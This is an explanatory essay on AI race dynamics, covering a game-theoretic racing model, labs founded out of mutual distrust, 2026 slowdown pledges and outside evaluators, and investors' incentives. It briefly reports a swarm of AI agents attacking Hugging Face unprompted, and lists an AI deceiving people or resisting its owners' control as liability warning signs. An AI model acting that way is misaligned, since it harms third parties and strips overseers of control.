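A real laboratory can also cut its precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how far it would cut them.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

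A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*, or how much worse it considers a rival's safe success than its own. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Distrusting a rival's goals produces high enmity, and so does simply wanting to be the winner.

The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, the most skilled team usually wins even if it is careful. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally skilled, and the winner is the one that takes the fewest precautions.

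Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and enmity 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. But it also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same for the same reason. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are each 0.005.

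That is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can do better by changing only its own. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the general formula for the safety level is

s = µ / (e·n)

with total safety whenever the formula gives 1 or more. Two sensible teams have brought themselves to a 50% chance of disaster, and by their own scoring they have both lost by it. With total safety, each would have had an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. At the equilibrium, each can expect only 0.25.

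Both teams would therefore gain from a treaty requiring total safety, but each would be tempted to break it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At total safety (s = 1), a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.010 and loses 0.005. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same cut gains only 0.005, which equals the loss, and the teams keep to total safety without a treaty.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

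| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every version of the model. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the danger falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

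The oddest result is that the race is at least as dangerous when every team knows every team's capability as when no team knows any. If all capabilities are known, the strongest team wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2. Winning would then be worth about 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. If the leader took more precautions, the second team would have a reason to overtake it, so a close rival limits how careful the leader can be.

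The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts. It assumes that any team can be completely safe by going slowly and that all the teams are equally hostile to each other. It also leaves out time, so no team can delay to allow more research. At most, the direction of each factor's effect carries over to the real world.

Armstrong and his co-authors don't treat distrust of care separately, but their scoring shows what it would do. Suppose a team has no enmity at all and wishes its rivals well. It puts its own safety at 0.8 and theirs at 0.4. Its own victory is then worth 0.8 to it and a rival's is worth 0.4, which is exactly how things would look to a team with enmity 0.5 that thought everyone's safety was 0.8. So a friendly laboratory that believes it is the careful one can want to win as badly as a hostile one does. (At least it has a reason not to become as careless as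 its rivals, since that would destroy the advantage it is racing to protect.)

### How distrust produced more competitors

In 2015 Google owned DeepMind, then the best-known laboratory trying to build AGI. That May, Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, emailed Elon Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.) When the two men and their co-founders announced OpenAI that December, they said the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

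This is distrust of other people's restraint, and also much distrust of their aims. In the model, a lone team has no rival and so no reason to skimp on safety. When a second team enters, with µ = 1, enmity 1 and no information, the danger rises from zero to 50%. Someone who thought Google's success would be as bad as a disaster would still be right to enter, because his expected score is 0.25 if he competes and 0 if he stays out. For everyone who doesn't mind who wins, the second team's entry lowers the expected score from 1 to 0.5.

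That alone isn't a fair verdict on OpenAI. Google might soon have had other competitors, and it could have been careless without any. The model also doesn't treat a tyrant controlling a safe AI as a disaster, though that was close to the founders' main worry. Whether they made things better depends on how bad a Google victory would have been, which nobody knows. The same kind of distrust arose inside OpenAI, where the founders fought in 2017 over which of them should control it.

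Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. He describes the company's purpose as reducing the overall risk from AI, compared with a world without Anthropic. The company would build carefully, publish its safety methods and show that responsible practices could succeed commercially. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He gives the example of recruits who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

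Such an effect would matter in the race model, where precautions only slow a team down. If precautions also attract good engineers and customers, being careful sets a team back less, and every team has less reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and his co-authors thought that technology largely determines the trade-off between safety and speed, so this would add to the options they considered.

But Anthropic also adds another fast team to the race. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz accepts that the recruitment effect exists but thinks Anthropic draws other companies into both the Race to the Top and the race for capability. If the "top" is still far from safe, as he believes, that is a bad trade. Amodei himself says that a company in second place can also pull others upwards to some extent.

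Defenders of a new laboratory often reply that others are already racing. The race model gives this some support. With µ = 1, enmity 1 and no information, the danger is 50% with two teams, 67% with three, 75% with four and 80% with five. Each newcomer adds less danger than the one before, so the argument is stronger for the fifth laboratory than for the second. The LessWrong post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* concedes that Anthropic may not bring powerful AI any closer, since several other organisations are racing anyway. Its author is more sceptical that Anthropic can get much of a lead over more dangerous competitors, and doesn't see how its strategy makes sense without one. In the race model too, a lead is what lets a team take precautions.

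More laboratories followed. Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He said he wanted an AI that sought the truth, because he thought OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, promising to shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. "Racing to the Precipice", a paper by Armstrong and others, recommends nearly the opposite, encouraging groups to merge as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Groups won't easily merge if their leaders distrust each other's aims or each want to be in charge.

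### The United States and China

Governments have the same problem and fewer ways to solve it. An American laboratory can invite outside researchers to check its promises, but it is hard to imagine the American or Chinese government letting the other's inspectors work in its most advanced laboratory. The two governments also distrust each other's aims more than two companies in San Francisco do.

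Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips. This makes sense in the race model, where a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But China can take the controls as proof of hostility, and it reacted in a similar way to Amodei's September essay. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Beijing called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook", and the newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes that is in a prisoner's dilemma, and good information about the other side's restraint won't change his mind.

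The White House did take a more modest step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's November essay welcomes. The hotline may reduce distrust of the other side's care, because each side could learn that a strange attack on its computers was an accident, but it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

Fear of China gives the United States as a whole a reason to keep its lead in AI, but it doesn't give one American company a reason to beat another. Amodei estimates in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American laboratories took three months longer over safety, they would keep at least half of any lead of six months or more. Amodei himself thinks the country is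 far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates.

### What endorsements are worth

If someone were racing only because he doubted that others would hold back, he should slow down once they verifiably did. In 2026 the people who run the main laboratories came closer than ever to testing whether this was true of them.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the tools to coordinate don't exist yet. They asked the United States government to back an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international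 coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories agreed on little beyond the text, which asks for the ability to slow down but doesn't call for anyone to use it. One signatory from Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic.

Amodei went further on 12 September, when he said two things had convinced him that the industry must slow down. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others.

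Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk named no policy. But ETV Bharat reported that month that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and that he cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns. If companies can generally hold back on their own like this, the assurance problem is smaller than the others say.

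Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord's commitments, which include working with an independent auditor or evaluator, are voluntary.

We can learn very little about motives from endorsements of this kind. A's managers want B to slow down in the assurance game, and they want it even more in the prisoner's dilemma, because they could then race ahead and win. In either game, they would praise a joint slowdown in public, since they lose nothing by praising it. So we should expect support for pacing both from people who are sincerely afraid and from people who hope their rivals will take the advice.

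The company in the lead has another reason to like a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for everyone to slow down. Karpf would object even if the concern were genuine, because he doesn't think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and he also says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

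### What the laboratories had done by December

The two kinds of player can be told apart by conduct that would put someone who planned to cheat at a disadvantage, such as letting outsiders check on them. Both leading companies allowed some outside checking, though less than the September pledges suggested.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) reports that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October with nearly the same access as employees. But the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie.

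OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thinks the groups are well chosen and their work is valuable, but says their access falls short of what Altman promised.

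OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them said they believed it was over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

In November METR published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data, separate from the embedded work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that, in METR's view, Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic blacked out some of the details. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive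 and that explaining them might give others a road map for going faster.

McCandlish's worry resembles the race model's odd result that teams take more risks when they know each other's capability. But companies can't verify a slowdown without revealing some information. Pachocki took that risk on 22 November, when he published OpenAI's internal figures for *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (a lower figure is better). He proposed that laboratories agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor their models better. He admitted that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Because that information is valuable to competitors, publishing it is better evidence of good faith than Altman's pledge was.

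Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that Pachocki announced no agreement between companies and no rule in force, so the proposal bound nobody. Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between laboratories, which use different data, and they miss whatever a model gains in later training. Comparable figures from other laboratories weren't available when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* appeared.

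OpenAI dropped the release of one model in September after poor safety tests, but in November it released two others, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. Both companies said they meant to pace the work, not stop it, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

The clearest case of slowing came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that the company would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It would also wait 14 days before using any new model to help improve its successors.

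Six weeks is roughly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Anthropic gave it up before anyone had shown that a competitor was slowing, which a distrustful player in an assurance game wouldn't be expected to do. But if the doubled pace implied by METR's estimate held for a whole year and Anthropic lost six weeks completely, the remaining 46 weeks would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The actual loss would be smaller, since the delay affects only one stage of work on one model.

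Amodei suggests that a law might make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own. A company would behave this way if it were willing to wait longer but didn't trust its competitors to do the same. A company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down much might choose the same numbers, though it would have less reason to ask for a law that would bind it too.

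By the beginning of December nobody had passed or failed the full test, because no company had seen good proof that its rivals were slowing down. Part of the obstacle is legal. Amodei says that some useful coordination between companies would need the government's support, so the lack of an agreement doesn't prove that companies are unwilling to make one. Part of it is technical, since evaluators can confirm a delay much more easily than a model's safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test about anything outside the setting where it took place.

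METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to tell each company whether the other is keeping its word. If METR confirms that Anthropic held back for the six weeks, and OpenAI then delays a training run of its own, that would suggest OpenAI had been racing largely because it doubted Anthropic would hold back. If OpenAI's managers see the proof and use the six weeks to get ahead, they must have had some other reason to race. They may distrust Anthropic's care or its aims, or they may want to win.

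## Is it a bet on a very large payoff?

One reason to seek wealth and power during an AI transition is the size of the possible payoff. If AI profits grew into a windfall, even a small stake in the right company could be worth more than most fortunes in history. A small chance of such a gain appeals to professional investors, who want good returns, and to people with linear preferences, for whom twice the resources are always twice as good.

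Investors like long odds because they can place many bets and let a few successes pay for the failures. Someone with linear preferences, who values each additional unit of wealth as much as the last, likes long odds even on a single bet. If she can have either five galaxies for certain or a 10% chance of a hundred, she takes the gamble, because it is worth ten galaxies on average. A person who only wants to live comfortably takes the five, because far less than that would be enough.

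Selfish and altruistic people with linear preferences make somewhat different bets. A selfish person who wants galaxies for himself gains nothing when somebody else gets them. An altruist who wants the universe to hold as many happy lives as possible is just as pleased if someone with the same aim wins, so she has less need to own the winning shares herself. She also has more to lose from a catastrophe, because it would destroy all those future lives and not only the part of the future she might have owned.

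A rough calculation shows how cheap the future can look to such people. The part of the universe that humans could ever reach holds about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as our galaxy. If people could exchange all the world's present assets for it, a galaxy's worth would cost about $25,000. (The bargain is only as good as the promise behind it. Whoever holds power in a thousand years may not respect a deal in which somebody bought a galaxy for the price of a car.)

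Linear preferences can also lead people to accept almost certain ruin. Suppose a gambler can stake everything she has on a game that has a 51% chance of doubling it and otherwise leaves her with nothing. Each round raises her expected wealth by 2%, so if her preferences are linear, she always plays again. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is up by 22%, but she has a 99.9% chance of having nothing.

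### The investor's payoff

Most investors can find AI attractive without such unusual preferences. A shareholder's gains have no fixed limit, but she can lose only what she paid for her shares, because the law doesn't make her pay the company's debts.

Suppose a $1 million stake has a 90% chance of becoming worthless and a 10% chance of growing to $30 million. It returns $3 million on average, so it is a good investment even though it will probably fail. An investor who buys 20 such stakes in unrelated companies has about a 12% chance of losing everything. On average two of the companies succeed, and even one success returns $30 million on the $20 million she invested.

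Spreading money across twenty AI companies makes losing everything less likely only if the companies don't all fail together. They might, for instance if their customers decided that AI wasn't worth the price. If they all succeed or all fail together, the average return is still three times the money, but the chance of losing everything is 90%, the same as with a single company.

Anthropic shows how large one success can be. It was valued at $461 million in the first funding round of 2021, according to *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* (Singh, 2026). In November 2026 it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, more than 3,000 times as much. The first investors gained less than that because each later round created new shares, which reduced their percentage of the company. But an investor who ended up with a third of her original percentage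 would have made about 1,000 times her money, enough to pay for about a thousand failed bets of the same size.

When payoffs are this uneven, missing a winner costs far more than backing a loser. The investment firm Iconiq turned Anthropic down before leading the company's $13 billion round in late 2025, at a valuation of $183 billion. Iconiq's founder, Divesh Makan, said a few months later that he wished the firm had invested more. Investors who saw this have a reason to back the next AI laboratory even if they aren't sure that it will work or that it should exist.

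### What investors were paying in late 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company priced them at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It raised about $79 billion from the sale, and seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. It also reported a loss of $104 billion, mostly because of how it accounts for certain loans that lenders can exchange for shares.

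OpenAI was finding it harder to raise money. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that on 1 December the company was still trying to complete a round of up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. It had also postponed its stock market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027. By December, Anthropic was trading at about $1.4 trillion, a little below its opening valuation.

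People who cared only about the largest possible outcome would hardly haggle over these prices. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes an estimate by the journalist Garrison Lovely, based on the economist Anton Korinek's models, that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion if it built AGI. Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly", partly because each extra dollar of profit is worth less than the one before. But an investor who took it seriously would break even at $1.25 trillion if the chance of that outcome were only 4% and the shares were otherwise worthless. (That leaves out the years of waiting and the new shares the company would issue.)

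The investors who held back compared OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter, about $13.5 billion, with Anthropic's $567 million, and thought the two companies shouldn't have such similar valuations. This suggests that many of them were valuing the companies as ordinary businesses and giving little weight to the small chance of a very large payoff.

Many shareholders will not be betting on AI deliberately. WOKV's *What to know before Anthropic goes public* says that Anthropic will almost certainly end up in ordinary Americans' retirement accounts, because many of those accounts hold funds that automatically buy the companies in an index. Owning AI shares is therefore weak evidence about anyone's motives unless the owner chose the shares.

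### OpenAI's promise to limit the payoff

OpenAI once tried to attract investors with a large payoff while limiting how large it could be. It had started as a nonprofit, but by 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could get back up to 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

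The company said it did this to raise capital, and to offer employees something like a start-up's shares, while still serving its mission of benefiting all of humanity. It justified the figure of 100 by the risks the first investors were taking, and expected to offer later investors less. It also said that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff.

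OpenAI had no revenue at the time. That spring, Sam Altman told an audience that the company had no idea how it might earn any, according to Brian Merchant's report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Altman said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make them a return. When people laughed, he said he really believed it.

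People arguing about the cap often cite another remark Altman made in 2019. Lovely reports, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that Altman said OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" and that this "is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". A light cone is everything that a signal sent from Earth could ever reach. On this account, the cap was meant to stop the investors' bet from giving them a claim on all future value.

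A cap on returns can remove most of a stake's average value without driving investors away. Suppose a stake has a 90% chance of returning nothing, a 9% chance of returning 50 times the money and a 1% chance of returning 10,000 times. The average return is 104.5 times the money. Capping returns at 100 times lowers the average to 5.5 times, a drop of about 95%, but the stake is still an excellent investment for someone who wants to be rich. Only a person who wants the biggest possible share of the future has a strong reason to refuse the cap.

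OpenAI loosened the cap before removing it. Altman said in 2021 that it had fallen to a single-digit multiple of investment, apparently for new investors, as the company had planned. But press reports in 2023 said it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years.

OpenAI then decided to drop the cap. *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* argued that ordinary shares would let the company raise the capital it needed "with conventional terms like others in this space". Altman gave a second reason in a letter to employees, which OpenAI published in May 2025 in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with "many great AGI companies".

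Altman's second reason has some merit. If several companies compete, customers can play them off against each other, and no single group of investors is likely to capture all future value. But the less likely a return above 100 times the investment is, the less the first investors lose by keeping their returns capped at that level. Competition explains the change better through its effect on fundraising, since a laboratory that limits new investors to single-digit multiples of their investment will struggle against one that offers unlimited returns. If so, one company can't keep a low cap for long unless its rivals adopt one too.

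The new structure took effect in October 2025. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit kept control and now held shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company. It would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. Taylor argued that the better the company did, the more the nonprofit could give away.

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how large the payoff turns out to be. The finance columnist Matt Levine had estimated that investors could collect about $272 billion in all under the old caps. If investors would have taken everything up to that amount and the nonprofit everything above it, the two arrangements compare like this:

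| Total value paid out | Nonprofit's part under the old caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $978 billion | $325 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with 26% if the total stays below about $370 billion and much worse if it goes far above that. It gave up most of the very large outcomes, the ones the cap was for. (The table leaves out the extra shares that the nonprofit may receive. It also leaves out what the company promised to later investors, and Mowshowitz thinks Levine's figure was too low even when he made it.)

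Mowshowitz calls the change a theft of more than $250 billion, perhaps more than $500 billion. He accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but sees no need to have lifted the caps on existing investments. He is happier with the rules on control, provided the company respects them. They allow a committee of the nonprofit to stop the release of a model without regard to profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change go ahead after nearly a year of talks.

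### Why harm to other people isn't in the price

Anthropic's filing for its share sale warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Buyers could have read this warning, and they paid more than the company had first asked. They weren't necessarily careless, because a share price reflects what the owner can expect to receive, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares.

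Suppose two companies each offer the stake described earlier, with a 10% chance of returning 30 times the money. In the first company, the other 90% is bankruptcy. In the second, there is an 80% chance of bankruptcy and a 10% chance that the company's AI kills everyone. Shares in both return nothing in those other cases, so both have the same average return of three times the money. A buyer who looked only at returns would pay the same price for each.

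Suppose the managers of the second company could raise its chance of success from 10% to 11% by skipping some safety tests, but doing so would double the chance that everyone dies. The average return would rise from 3 to 3.3 times the money invested, so the share price should go up.

An investor will pay less for AI shares if she might die, as in Chen's model, but the risk that everyone else will die too doesn't lower the amount further.

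Courts can make companies take some harm into account by making them pay for the damage. That works for a faulty product, but a company worth $1.4 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and its shareholders don't have to make up the difference. Courts also can't make a company pay for human extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a way to make companies pay earlier, for smaller accidents that resemble the beginning of a disaster. His formula for the damages is

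D = (M + H) × F^N

Here H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed extra amount and F is a number greater than 1. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident, such as the AI improving itself, deliberately deceiving people or resisting its owners' control. With M at $1 million, H at $9 million and F at 2, an accident with five warning signs would cost the company $320 million. Shareholders would then have a reason to care about near misses. But the method works only if near misses happen and the company survives long enough to learn from them.

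### Why someone who expects a catastrophe may still buy

A person who thinks that AI companies endanger the world may still have a financial reason to buy their shares, because her own purchase hardly changes the danger. Suppose, with an invented figure, that another $100 billion for AI development would raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. If she adds $10,000, she raises it by one in a billion. Even if she values her life at $10 million, the added risk to herself amounts to an expected loss of one cent, and she may expect to make $1,000 on the shares.

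The same purchase looks quite different to someone who cares about everybody. A $10,000 investment with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people causes eight deaths on average.

That calculation assumes the company wouldn't otherwise have had her $10,000, and for an altruist almost everything depends on how far that is true. If she buys from another shareholder, the company receives nothing directly. If she stays out of a new share sale, somebody else will probably buy the shares she would have bought. The average falls from eight deaths to less than a hundredth of one if the company ends up with only $10 more because of her.

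### An invitation to invest in Anthropic

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the dangers of AI, faced this decision in Anthropic's first funding round. He described it in a 2025 comment on Nick Bostrom's proposal for *open global investment*, in which people and governments around the world would buy into the companies building AGI. Dai wrote that Anthropic had invited him to invest at a valuation of $1 billion (Singh's figure for that round is $461 million), and that he had declined to avoid adding to the danger. At Dai's figure, a $100,000 stake would have been worth about $140 million by December 2026, before dilution from new shares.

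Dai's main concern was that investing would suggest that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that he thought Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. The company had invited several people known for worrying about AI to invest, and he believed it wanted their implicit endorsement. He considered whether it might instead have wanted them to hold it to account, but as he recalled, they would have invested through a separate fund whose manager held all the votes. Anthropic explained that start-ups commonly do this. Dai thought that was probably true but not reassuring, since other arrangements would have let the investors vote.

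This experience shaped Dai's objection to Bostrom's plan. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, he argues that the plan would reward laboratory leaders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely.

One commenter replied that Dai could have invested and said publicly that he wasn't endorsing the company. The commenter argued that Dai's money would have been trivial compared with everyone else's, that the founders would have become just as rich without it, and that the great majority of potential investors would have ignored his decision. The commenter also thought that Dai had already shown he was sincere, and warned against a "purity spiral", in which people compete to be the most morally pure.

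Another commenter rejected this for four reasons. The first was that early money matters more, because a new company may not be able to replace an investor as easily as one with hundreds of willing investors. But Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and led Anthropic's first funding round, says Anthropic's founders would have had no more trouble setting up the company without him and could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. As he understands it, they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy.

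If Tallinn is right, other investors could have supplied the money, but not the freedom from commercial pressure that the safety-minded investors provided. It is hard to say whether that freedom made the world safer. It also isn't certain that the money was easy to find elsewhere. Singh reports that when Spark Capital became the first venture capital firm to lead an investment in Anthropic, in 2023, several other firms were more interested in OpenAI.

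The commenter's second reason was that endorsements attract talent. He thought most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people concerned about safety seemed to approve of it, so that approval accounted for a very large part of the company's value. Tallinn finds it plausible that investors concerned about safety helped attract the first recruits, though he isn't sure. This is a better reason for Dai's refusal than any financial argument, because a respected critic's endorsement is much harder to replace than his money.

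Third, an investor can't really criticise the company in public without consequences. The commenter expects the company to at least shut a critic out of later rounds, and says that companies usually ask investors, implicitly, not to say anything bad about them. He doesn't claim to show that Anthropic did this to anyone.

His last reason was that owning the shares influences the owner. Someone who stands to lose a fortune if the government regulates AI strictly will find it harder to argue for strict regulation. Such an investor will also spend time among people with a strong incentive to win him over. The commenter conceded that at least one investor in Anthropic and similar companies had plausibly made the right choice, but he thought that most had done nothing to counteract these effects and had caused harm.

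In reply to Dai's more general complaint about rewards, Bostrom pointed out that what people earn in most of the economy has little to do with whether they make a global catastrophe more or less likely. He argued that those who put time or money into AI companies did so under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He thought praise and blame might be a better way to take account of what they had done. Governments could still raise taxes under his plan, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the rate on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, but a tax close to 100% would be incompatible with it.

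This is a reasonable defence of people who have already invested. It is weaker for people who haven't, because if a government announced a special tax today, next year's buyers would know about it before they invested. Dai's worry was also partly about incentives, which affect people who are still deciding.

Dai drew another lesson from his refusal. Some AI researchers hope that if a misaligned AI found a good way to gain influence, people could copy its strategy and keep up. Dai asked how he could copy a strategy he thought was wrong. His case suggests a similar problem among investors, because when people who fear AI refuse to buy, the shares, the votes and later the fortunes go to people who fear it less.

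### Buying AI shares in order to give

Some people who fear AI have bought shares in AI companies so they can spend the profits on making AI safer. Tallinn says this is roughly his own policy, and that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, have followed similar ones.

Besides offering the hope of high returns, the shares do best when the money is most needed. This resembles buying AI shares as personal insurance, except that the owner is insuring a cause. Suppose a donor has $10 million, and AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. A dollar spent on safety does three units of good if AI advances fast and one unit if it advances slowly. Ordinary shares double her money either way, so on average she does 40 million units of good. AI shares turn the $10 million into $38 million in the fast case and $2 million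 in the slow one. The average return is the same, but she now does 58 million units of good on average.

AI shares lose their advantage if money does less good when AI moves fast. There may be too few researchers to hire by then, or too little time for their work to matter. If a dollar does only half a unit of good in the fast case, ordinary shares yield 15 million units and AI shares 10.5 million. So a donor who expects a very sudden transition should probably give her money away now.

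Critics also ask whether the investments do more harm than the donations do good. When asked, Tallinn agreed that the question was open and said that people at his philanthropic fund often discuss their uncertainty about whether an effort helps or hurts. A donor can reduce the problem by buying only shares that already trade on a stock exchange, because her money then goes to the previous owner rather than the company. But if many people do this, the price rises and the company can raise more capital by selling new shares.

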